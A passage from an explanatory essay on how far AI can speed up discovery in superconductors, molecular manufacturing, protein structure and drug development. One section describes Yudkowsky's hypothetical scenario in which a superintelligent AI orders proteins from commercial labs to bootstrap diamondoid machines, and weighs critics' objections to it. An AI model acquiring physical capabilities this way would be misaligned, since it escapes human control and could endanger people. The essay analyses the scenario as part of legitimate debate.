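For H₃S, a compound of hydrogen and sulfur, a team at Jilin University in China calculated an ω of about 1,335 K and a λ of 2.19 at a pressure of 200 GPa, about two million atmospheres. The formula then gives 204 K for the lowest μ and 191 K for the highest. The team published this in November 2014, weeks before Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz, Germany, reported superconductivity at about 190 K in compressed hydrogen sulfide. In 2015 Eremets's group reported 203 K.

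The Mainz group set out to test ordinary hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, because an earlier calculation had predicted that it would superconduct at about 80 K. Under pressure, the H₂S broke up and formed H₃S, a much better superconductor that the calculation had not predicted.

| Compound | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| CaH₆ | 220–235 K at 150 GPa (2012) | 215 K at 172 GPa (2022) |
| H₃S | 191–204 K at 200 GPa (2014) | 203 K at 155 GPa (2015) |
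| LaH₁₀ | 274–286 K at 210 GPa (2017) | about 250 K at 170 GPa (2019) |
| Lanthanum–scandium–hydrogen | 316 K at 167 GPa, 331 K at 250 GPa (2024) | 271–298 K at 195–266 GPa (2025, claimed) |

The first three predictions are within about 15% of the measured temperatures, which is impressive for compounds nobody had made, though the pressures differ. But the table is skewed towards successes. The theorists who predicted LaH₁₀ also expected its yttrium counterpart, YH₁₀, to superconduct above 300 K, and experimenters have failed to make it even at higher pressures than the theory required.

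These hydrides also avoid some of the difficulties that A-Lab met. The basic recipe is simple. Researchers squeeze a metal and a source of hydrogen between two diamonds and heat them with a laser. Hydrogen and metal atoms are so different that they rarely swap places, and the theory of pairing through vibrations was already well established. Even so, the time from prediction to measurement ranged from weeks for H₃S to ten years for CaH₆.

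The newest claim is of what would be the first room-temperature superconductor. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System*, compressed a lanthanum–scandium alloy with ammonia borane, a compound that releases hydrogen when heated. They report zero resistance in 13 runs, with the resistance starting to fall at temperatures up to 298 K. Magnetic fields lowered the critical temperature, as expected for a superconductor. The result fits the 2024 prediction, which some of the same researchers had made.

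All 13 runs come from one team, though, so the claim should be considered provisional until another laboratory repeats the result. *Nature* retracted two earlier claims of superconductivity near room temperature, in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 a South Korean team claimed to have a superconductor that needed no added pressure, but Chemical Processing's *AI Accelerates Search For Higher-Temperature Superconductors* reports that attempts to reproduce it failed. Even if the new result holds, a speck of material squeezed to two million atmospheres is no use for a power cable, which would need a similar material that works at ordinary pressure.

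### Copper oxides, where the theory is still missing

The superconductors that work at ordinary pressure and fairly high temperatures came from experiment. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's Zurich laboratory, found that an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper began to lose its resistance at around 35 K. The previous record was 23 K. Within a year other researchers had reached 93 K by replacing the lanthanum with yttrium, which made it possible to cool the material cheaply with liquid nitrogen. By 1993 a mercury compound had reached about 135 K.

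Forty years later, physicists still have no agreed theory of why these materials superconduct. The same fundamental equation describes both copper oxides and hydrides, but electrons in copper oxides repel each other so strongly that the behaviour of each depends on where the others are. The usual approximations in DFT average out much of this dependence. Early DFT calculations predicted that La₂CuO₄, the parent compound of the first of these superconductors, was a metal, but it is an insulator.

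Physicists often study a simplified model in which electrons hop between copper atoms on a grid. Each atom can hold no electrons, one electron of either spin, or two electrons, so it has four possible states. A patch of 20 atoms has 4²⁰, or about 10¹², possible arrangements. This is Kohn's exponential wall again. Designers cannot avoid it here by calculating only the total energy, because the pairing depends on how the electrons move together.

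A search through databases like GNoME's would probably have missed the discovery for another reason. La₂CuO₄ is an insulator that becomes a superconductor when barium replaces some of its lanthanum, and the barium atoms sit at random positions. A list of perfectly ordered crystals would therefore contain the insulator but not the superconductor.

Copper oxides are a more hopeful case for people who expect a lot from AI than they first appear. Physicists already know the underlying laws and have basic measurements from four decades of experiments, but they lack a good theory or a much better approximate method. Researchers could check either one against those measurements immediately, then use it to help choose which new compounds to make. Nobody knows whether present AI models could find the missing idea.

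Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that frontier AI models made little progress in an early trial on other problems in the field. Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up, asked academics to set five open problems and gave the models several days on each. That is a short trial, and Fernholz thinks newer models or more computing power might do better. A team at Tulane University is running a more direct test. Chemical Processing reports that the team has nine months and $750,000 in federal funding to show that AI can speed up the search for superconductors.

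### Automated laboratories and the wait for a product

More robots would shorten the queue of untested predictions. At A-Lab's 2023 rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals, and 100 laboratories would need about three. The robots have probably become faster since. Scientific American reports that A-Lab now runs rounds of experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In New York, Radical AI can make and characterise more than 25 alloys in a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

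Periodic Labs, based in Menlo Park, California, has the clearest connection to the earlier disputes because one of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, worked on both GNoME and A-Lab. The other, Liam Fedus, helped create ChatGPT. Contrary Research says the company's first laboratory makes materials from powders because mixing and heating them is cheap to automate.

Fedus explains why the company needs a laboratory in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an interview reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Published papers leave out details of the synthesis and almost never report failures, so a model is trained on examples in which nearly every experiment works. He says a superintelligent system could read all the papers, run simulations and form hypotheses, but could get no further until someone tested them.

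Soon after the laboratory started, it was also producing more data than his team could interpret. In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Neon, which interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. A-Lab's critics had focused on this step. Periodic says Neon outperforms GPT-6 Astra, but the company built the benchmark itself. Testing Neon on the contested A-Lab samples, or on crystals whose disorder researchers have already measured by other methods, would be more convincing.

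No commercial product appears to use a crystal that an AI model was the first to predict. Discovered Materials, which works on materials for computer chips, told Fernholz that it expects to find one useful to industry in less than a year. Much of the work would remain after that discovery. Rock-Torcivia cites 10 to 20 years as the traditional time for developing a new material. The yttrium copper oxide of 1987 took about that long to become a practical wire, because it is a brittle ceramic and carries large currents only if its crystal grains line up. Manufacturers learned to deposit it as a thin, well-aligned layer on kilometres of metal tape.

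## Molecular manufacturing as a design from known physics

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has proposed molecular manufacturing, in which factories would use machines made of molecules to build other machines by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. This is much further from present practice than the crystals on GNoME's list, which a chemist might make by mixing and heating. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) analyses the idea using established physics, but more than 30 years later nobody has built a machine that manufactures anything this way.

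### What Drexler proposed

In 1981 Drexler argued that learning to design proteins would open a path to machines that can position reactive groups with atomic precision. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) he called such machines assemblers. He worked out the technical case in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and then in *Nanosystems*.

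Later studies favour desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves, according to *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. The change avoids some objections. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that scarce iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine copying itself in the open might face a similar shortage, but a factory's owner can supply whatever it needs.

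In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and chemists choose conditions that favour the product they want. In Drexler's factory, binding sites would pick the right molecules from the raw material and pass them into a sealed, inert interior. Belts and rollers would bring them to the growing part, and jointed arms would do the less regular work. Larger devices would join small blocks into bigger ones until the product was large enough to see. *Nanosystems* also covers bearings, gears, pumps, motors and a mechanical computer that uses sliding rods for logic.

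The preferred material is diamond or something similarly stiff, which Drexler and his followers call "diamondoid". MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) describes four tools that might build such structures from carbon and hydrogen alone. The first pulls a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, leaving a reactive spot. The second adds a pair of carbon atoms, and the third inserts a single carbon atom into a bond. The fourth caps leftover reactive spots with hydrogen. An arm would have to hold these tools, so someone must make the first arm by another method.

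### Exploratory engineering

Drexler's method is known as exploratory engineering, though *Nanosystems* calls it "theoretical applied science". The designer uses only established laws, chooses parts that are easy to analyse even if others would work better, and leaves wide margins for errors in the calculation. The result is a lower bound on how well a device could perform, but it does not show how to build the device. Drexler compares his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for a rocket's speed in 1903, 54 years before a rocket put anything into orbit.

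*Nanosystems* describes a path to the finished factory, working backwards. A smaller, simpler system could build the factory, a softer system working in liquid could build that smaller system, and chemists could assemble the softer system from proteins or other large molecules. The book only outlines these stages, whereas its calculations for the finished machines are quite detailed.

One of the basic calculations concerns heat. Atoms jiggle constantly, and an arm that shakes too much will put its molecule in the wrong place. If the arm behaves like a spring, the typical error at its tip is

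σ = √(k_B·T / k_s)

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and k_s is the arm's stiffness, the force needed to push the tip sideways by a given distance. The arm that MIT Technology Review describes is 100 nanometres long and about 30 nanometres thick. A solid diamond rod of that size, fixed at one end, has a stiffness of about 125 newtons per metre. The real arm would be partly hollow and have roughly 100 moving parts, so a cautious designer might assume a stiffness of only 10 newtons per metre.

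At 300 kelvin, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a typical error of 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tip ends up closer to the wrong atom only if it strays by more than 0.125 nanometres, about six times the typical error. The table shows how often that happens along one direction.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical error (nanometres) | Chance of reaching the wrong atom |
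|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 1 in 19 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ |

According to MIT Technology Review, a factory of this kind needs fewer than one error in a billion operations, and an arm with a stiffness of 10 just meets that requirement. Doubling the stiffness cuts the error rate by a factor of several hundred million, but an arm half as stiff as expected would fail far too often.

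This calculation is about as reliable as engineering calculations get. It uses long-established laws, and its main measured input, the stiffness of diamond, was known long before Drexler began. But it shows only that the molecule will arrive in the right place. Whether the molecule then forms the intended bond depends on its chemistry, which is harder to calculate reliably.

Margins help with the chemistry too. If the barrier to an unwanted reaction is one electronvolt higher than the barrier to the wanted one, the unwanted reaction is about 10¹⁷ times slower at room temperature. One electronvolt is 23 kcal/mol, several times the average errors of the DFT methods tabulated earlier, so a designer who can choose reactions with margins this large does not need chemical accuracy. The difficulty is finding enough such reactions to build a whole machine.

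### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. The Foresight Institute quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". The magazine published Drexler's case, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, that month.

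Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate control. Enzymes also work without fingers, as do ribosomes, the machines in cells that make proteins.

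Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where a factory would get its enzymes. He said that enzymes work only in water and so cannot make crystals of silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. This claim was too strong, because by the 1980s Alexander Klibanov at MIT had shown that some enzymes keep working in organic solvents with almost no water. The objection also did not apply to Drexler's design, which contains no enzymes. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would replace the liquid, and that keeping molecules apart until they are needed would prevent most side reactions. He expected each device to carry out about a million reactions a second. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or pick another product.

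Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. Pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, he wrote, but not usually the desired one, because all the atoms involved have to move together in the right way. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a device that nobody had proposed. On the length of the list, Drexler could cite the analysis in *Nanosystems* and computer studies by Ralph Merkle and others, but he could not cite any factory-style reactions that anyone had carried out. The physicist Richard Jones, a critic of the proposal, takes a similar view of the book in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He finds no obvious errors or broken physical laws, but says that Drexler often had to make plausible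 estimates under considerable uncertainty.

A committee of the US National Research Council considered molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems would achieve, or their error rates, speed and efficiency, and that nobody could identify the best research path. The committee did not declare molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. Exploratory engineering is meant to give confidence before any such demonstration, so the committee in effect declined to accept its results as a forecast.

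### The attempt to build with diamond

Merkle and Robert Freitas led the most direct attempt, the Nanofactory Collaboration, from the early 2000s. They planned to place carbon atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, all by about 2023, with commercial factories to follow by 2030. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, traces what happened to the project.

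The group produced about a dozen peer-reviewed papers, and all the publications that titotal found were theoretical. One paper examined a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small diamond-like cage with two of its carbon atoms replaced by germanium or silicon, which held the pair more loosely. DFT calculations showed that the tool was stable by itself and that the pair would readily bond to the surface. But they also showed that two tools that touched would fuse or pull hydrogen off each other, and that a withdrawing tool would need about one electronvolt less energy to take the pair back with it than to leave the pair behind.

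In simulations of the moving atoms, the germanium tool failed four times out of five and the silicon tool failed every time. A later paper by the group used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tool always worked. titotal doubts this, because the atoms would have to end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, though one reader replied that vibrations could favour that arrangement. No successful experiment has settled the question.

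The collaboration had only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who joined after criticising the whole idea in a debate in 2004. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Individual atoms on the relevant diamond surface are extremely hard to see, and apparently only one group had ever managed it. Without an image, the experimenters could not tell whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon and used a microscope tip to flip atoms mechanically between two positions, but it never placed a carbon pair on diamond.

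A better simulation of the tool would not have removed this obstacle, but an AI that had read the surface-science literature might have avoided it, because specialists already knew that diamond is hard to image. The AI could have recommended silicon from the start and saved most of the ten months.

### What experiments have done with single atoms

Moving atoms one at a time is an established technique. In 1990, IBM researchers wrote the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms on nickel cooled to four degrees above absolute zero. In 1999, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell University used a microscope tip to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two. Positional chemistry had therefore worked at least once before Smalley's article appeared. Lee and Ho triggered the reaction electrically, but by 2003 another team had moved selected silicon atoms using mechanical force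 alone.

Success rates remain far below what a factory would need. In 2019 chemists from Oxford and IBM made a ring of 18 carbon atoms by using voltage pulses to knock carbon monoxide groups off a larger molecule, which worked in 13% of attempts. A different starting molecule raised this to 64% the following year. A ribosome makes about one mistake in 10,000 steps, but even at that rate, an arm of four million atoms assembled one atom at a time would contain about 400 errors. Speed is also a problem, since a microscope that placed one atom a minute would take almost eight years to build the arm.

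By 2023 titotal considered research on diamond "fairly dead", but a reader replied that at least two companies were still working on it. One company in this field, CBN Nano Technologies in Canada, has since demonstrated something close to the first tool in the 1997 article. In a 2025 preprint, its team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, reported that specially made molecules fixed to a silicon surface repeatedly pulled hydrogen atoms off a microscope tip brought close to them. The molecules' reactive end is a pair of triple-bonded carbon atoms, as in the earlier proposal. This is good evidence that one reaction on Drexler's list works under positional control. Nobody appears to have used such tools to build a diamond structure.

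Other researchers have made molecular machines without mechanical positioning. A British team built a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up, moves and releases a smaller molecule. DNA can fold itself into cubes, flasks and simple robots, one of which targeted tumours in mice. These devices resemble the early, liquid-based stages in *Nanosystems* more than its final factory. The results show that chemists can build moving molecular parts, but not that such parts can make stiffer ones.

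### Could an AI find the path by thinking?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity if companies build it with present methods, has long used Drexler's machines as an example of what a superintelligence could do. In his scenario, reproduced in the discussion of titotal's essay, the AI first learns to predict the structures of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, receives the proteins, and has them mixed into a device like an artificial ribosome that responds to sound. That device makes a second generation of machines, the second generation makes a third, and the third makes diamondoid machines. He regards this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, since it might find something better.

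The argument has three premises: the final machines are possible, a route exists in which each generation of machines can build the next, and the AI can design each generation with few failed trials. *Nanosystems* supports the first premise. Cells also show that molecular machines can copy themselves, although they do so in water and with soft materials.

There is much less evidence for a route. titotal asks why a wobbly biological machine would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope, and how it would keep the tools from sticking together. The first question is serious because protein is a few hundred times less stiff than diamond. By the spring calculation, a protein arm with the dimensions given above would have a stiffness below 1 newton per metre and would often reach the wrong atom. A shorter arm is much stiffer, and early machines could handle larger blocks that tolerate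 bigger errors, as Drexler's staged plan suggests, but nobody has shown that either remedy leads all the way to building with diamond. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, published on a website that promotes molecular manufacturing, says a great many challenges stand in the way of even demonstrating feasibility.

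Critics focus on the third premise. titotal argues that exact quantum calculations will remain out of reach and that experimenters will still have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what went wrong. He guesses that, at the present rate of research, Drexler's technology is at least 60 years away, if it ever arrives. He thinks AI would speed this up, but perhaps not spectacularly.

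Some of titotal's points are weaker than others. He notes that good quantum simulations can take days or weeks, but one reader replied that an AI could easily wait that long. Another reader suggested that AI could produce a better approximation for DFT, and Microsoft's Skala has since made some progress towards that. titotal also limits his analysis to about a decade and assumes that AI won't rapidly improve itself, so his figure of 60 years is not an estimate for the superintelligence that Yudkowsky has in mind. But his evidence about laboratory work applies to any designer, because even a superintelligence would have to wait for samples.

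The time an AI would spend waiting for results depends on how many rounds of experiments the route to molecular manufacturing needs. Suppose there are 20 generations of machines, each design has a 10% chance of working, and a round of synthesis and testing takes two weeks. An AI that tested one design at a time would need about 200 rounds, or almost eight years. If it tested 50 different designs in each round, it would have a 90% chance of getting through all 20 generations in 20 rounds, or 40 weeks. Imperfect predictions could therefore be good enough if the AI had plenty of laboratory capacity.

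But the shorter estimate assumes that the designs fail independently. If all 50 depend on the same mistaken belief about a surface, or if nobody can see whether any worked, the extra designs do not help. The Nottingham team had this kind of problem with diamond. Two weeks is also optimistic for anything beyond ordering proteins. A-Lab's robots can mix and heat powders around the clock, but experiments with single atoms often need a vacuum, extreme cold and a carefully prepared tip.

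Yudkowsky's view therefore requires the AI to foresee both the shared problems and the individual ones from existing data. The critics' view requires at least some of these problems to be absent from that data and slow to investigate. A good test would be to have an AI predict the success rates of 20 untried positional reactions before a laboratory attempts them. If most of the predictions were right, Smalley's list would probably be longer than he thought, and the case for a short route would be stronger.

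## Protein structures and new drugs

Yudkowsky's scenario begins with an AI that can predict the structures of proteins, and much of that first step has already happened. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many structures about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. It learned from structures that experimenters had measured over almost 50 years, rather than simulating the physics of folding. But a protein's structure is only a small part of what a drug designer needs to know, and most drugs that enter human trials still fail.

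### Why simulating a fold takes so long

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, which are small molecules of 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme can refold by itself in a test tube, so its sequence alone must determine its shape. Folding follows the laws of quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, which physicists already knew.

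Most simulations of folding use a force field, which treats atoms as balls that attract and repel each other. The program calculates the movement of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water in steps of about two femtoseconds. Simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps. A graphics processor that simulates a microsecond a day would take almost three years to do this, and about 2,700 years for a protein that folds in a second.

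D. E. Shaw Research in New York built a supercomputer, Anton, for such simulations. In 2011 its researchers reported that 12 small proteins, 10 to 80 amino acids long, had folded in simulation into shapes close to the measured ones. Known physics, even in this simplified form, can therefore be enough to predict a small protein's shape.

Accuracy is also a problem for larger proteins. A folded protein is typically only 5 to 15 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain, because the large energies favoring each state nearly cancel. In a chain of 100 amino acids, an error of 0.1 kcal/mol per amino acid adds up to 10 kcal/mol if the errors all have the same sign. That could make the wrong shape look more stable than the right one.

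### How AlphaFold used old measurements

AlphaFold starts by searching databases of gene sequences for related proteins in other species. Their sequences contain indirect evidence about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may damage the protein unless the other changes too, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. A program that compares hundreds of related sequences can find such pairs and infer that they are probably close together in the folded protein.

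A neural network then works with two tables, one of the related sequences and one of what it has inferred about each pair of amino acids. It goes through 48 rounds of updating each table from the other and checking that the distances fit together. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The last part of the network places the amino acids in space. The program repeats the whole process three times to refine the result, and it also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

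The network learned these steps by comparing its predictions with measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. IFP notes that the archive dates from 1971, and it began with seven structures. DeepMind said in 2020 that it had trained AlphaFold on about 170,000. For most of them, researchers had to produce the protein, purify it, grow a crystal and measure how the crystal scattered X-rays, which could take months or years. The archive's American managers put the cost of replacing one structure at about $100,000, so replacing 170,000 would cost about $17 billion.

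DeepMind tested AlphaFold in a public competition whose organisers withheld the measured structures. Half of its predictions placed the protein's backbone within about 0.1 nanometres of the measured position, less than the width of a carbon atom. For the next best method, the distance was 0.28 nanometres. The result was strong evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy because entrants could not adjust their programs to fit the answers.

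The success depended on both kinds of data. DeepMind found that accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. AlphaFold also gives much less information about how a protein moves than about its structure. Coveney and Highfield (2026), in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, say that AlphaFold's predictions speed up drug design but cannot replace experiments. They add that newer models' predictions of how a protein and a drug fit together sometimes break the laws of physics and chemistry. Researchers in Basel showed this in 2025 by altering a protein on a computer so that it lost the amino acids that held a molecule in place. The models still put the molecule in the same spot, as if they had memorised its position.

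Trained models can also work in reverse, starting from what a protein should do and proposing one that does it. In January 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported using this approach to design small proteins that stick to snake toxins. The proteins protected 80 to 100% of mice from a lethal dose of toxin, depending on the dose and the protein. There were no measurements of these proteins to learn from, because they did not exist before, but the model had learned enough about proteins in general from the old archive to propose new ones that worked.

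Few fields have an archive like the Protein Data Bank. IFP thinks the best current models have mostly used up the easy opportunities, and that other fields will need new ways of measuring and collecting data. It mentions OpenBind, a British project to measure how, and how strongly, drug-like molecules attach to proteins. AlphaFold's successors need this information, and an AI cannot get it by analyzing the Protein Data Bank further.

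### Discoveries in the existing literature

AlphaFold found a pattern in one very large archive. Another way to use old data is to connect two facts that no one has connected before. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, did this with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes small arteries tighten and the fingers turn white and numb. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped easily. Other papers reported that fish oil thins blood, reduces clumping and relaxes arteries. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and called such links "undiscovered public knowledge".

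In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks, without knowing which. The researchers then cooled the patients' hands. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack at a follow-up visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The result supports Swanson's idea, but if fish oil did nothing, chance would still produce a difference this large in its favour about one time in eight. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit, and fish oil has not become a standard treatment.

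Swanson later used the same method to link magnesium deficiency to migraine. In a 1996 trial with 81 patients, attacks fell by 42% on magnesium and 16% on a placebo, but another trial that year, with 69 patients, found no benefit. Reading can produce a good hypothesis at almost no cost, but these hypotheses still needed trials.

Baricitinib, an arthritis drug, is a much stronger case. In February 2020, BenevolentAI, a London company, suggested the drug for COVID-19 after its scientists guided a search of a database of relationships that software had extracted from medical papers. In Britain's RECOVERY trial of 8,156 patients, 12% of those given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. US regulators allowed emergency use nine months after the suggestion and gave full approval in May 2022. The process was fast because doctors already knew the drug's dose and main side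 effects, and hospitals had plenty of patients whose outcomes would be clear within weeks.

Newer systems write hypotheses in ordinary language. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman discusses two that were published in *Nature*, Google's Co-Scientist and the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse's Robin. José Penadés at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species. In two days it proposed that they borrow tails from different viruses, a mechanism his group had spent years establishing in experiments but had not yet published. But the system had access to the group's 2023 paper, which already reported that these pieces of DNA take viral tails, so it had less left to work out than the two-day figure suggests.

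Robin proposed that ripasudil, a Japanese eye drug, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Human scientists tested the idea on cells and found that the drug helped the cells clear away debris. A reader of Blekhman's post points out that Robin had proposed using cells taken directly from the eye and the natural debris they consume. The laboratory used a standard cell line and plastic beads because these were quicker to get. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism but provides little evidence about whether the drug would preserve sight.

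### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The discovery resembles the early history of CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how Claude was asked to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Researchers already use enzymes of this kind in gene editing. About 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes in 21 hours and reduced some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. In the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, one copy noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside a known reverse transcriptase and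 a gene with no known function. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They report that the repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, produce separate pieces of RNA and are highly active while the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. People ran all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Feng Zhang, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". No one has yet published what ART does, and Anthropic has not shown that ART can edit genes.

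Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that his group had already identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published them. He classifies them as retrons, a known family of reverse transcriptase systems, and says they are nothing like CRISPR. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that his group had also analysed the data from a 2022 experiment that Claude, by Anthropic's account, found by itself.

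Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude. He suspects that Anthropic either used his material, which he thinks is less likely, or had its own scientists guide Claude towards sequences they already knew about. He says he has no proof. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team cannot see them. Yoon and colleagues say the session records show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA. Those records are good evidence of how Claude reached the result during the search, but they cannot show everything that influenced its training.

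Under either account, the pattern was already in public databases, so someone could find it without new data. If Mestre is right, a human group had found it four years earlier, and Claude's advantage was speed. Claude took 21 hours for a search that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. But Mestre's group has studied the system since 2022, and no one has yet published an account of its function. Determining the function requires experiments, and turning the system into a useful tool will require more of them.

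### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, called the target, and changing what it does. The table covers a new drug's development from the choice of a target to approval. The first four rows use estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010. The rest come from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, and its partners, who analysed 9,704 drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

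| Stage | Average time (years) | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Choose the most promising ones | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improve their strength and safety | 2.0 | 85% |
| Test in animals and in the laboratory | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase 1: safety, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2: first good evidence of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 | 29% |
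| Phase 3: confirmation in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 | 91% |

The stages of drug development add up to 16 years, and about one project in 36 succeeds. Only 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. Most of those years and most of the risk of failure come after the designer has finished the molecule. Richard Harrison reviewed phase 2 and 3 failures from 2013 to 2015 and attributed about half to lack of benefit and a quarter to safety problems.

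### Why nobody can calculate the effect in a patient

Calculations are most advanced for the first step, in which the drug attaches to its target. If researchers know the protein's structure, the best simulations can compare how strongly similar molecules attach, with an error of about 1 kcal/mol. As with reaction rates, an error of this size changes the predicted strength about fivefold. The simulations are accurate enough to help a chemist decide which molecules to make first.

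The drug must then reach the target in the right amount. The gut absorbs some of it, the liver breaks some of it down, and the rest spreads unevenly through the body. Existing models often predict the level in the blood reasonably well, but they rely on measurements of how fast human enzymes and tissues process the drug. That speed varies with a person's genes, age and other medicines. The drug may also attach to some of the body's thousands of other proteins.

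The hardest part is predicting what happens after the drug reaches its target. Blocking one protein changes the activity of others, and the cell may compensate by another route. Cells then affect each other through hormones, nerves and the immune system. Known physics governs all of this, but even the single human cell that Du describes is far too large to simulate atom by atom. A full simulation would also need the patient's starting condition, which nobody can measure in nearly enough detail. Biologists also often don't know whether the target causes the disease or is only a by-product of it.

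Existing data can still improve the odds of finding a drug that works. Some people are born with a gene variant that weakens or strengthens a possible drug target, so their health hints at what a drug acting on that target might do. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval as drugs without it. An AI could probably find more of these links, but only for variants found in people whose health has been recorded.

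### AI-designed drugs in trials

Coveney and Highfield wrote in January 2026 that no molecule discovered by AI had yet received full approval. Baricitinib does not count, because chemists had designed it years before researchers used software to identify a possible new use for it. They estimate that AI has saved several months, and sometimes a year, in discovering a drug.

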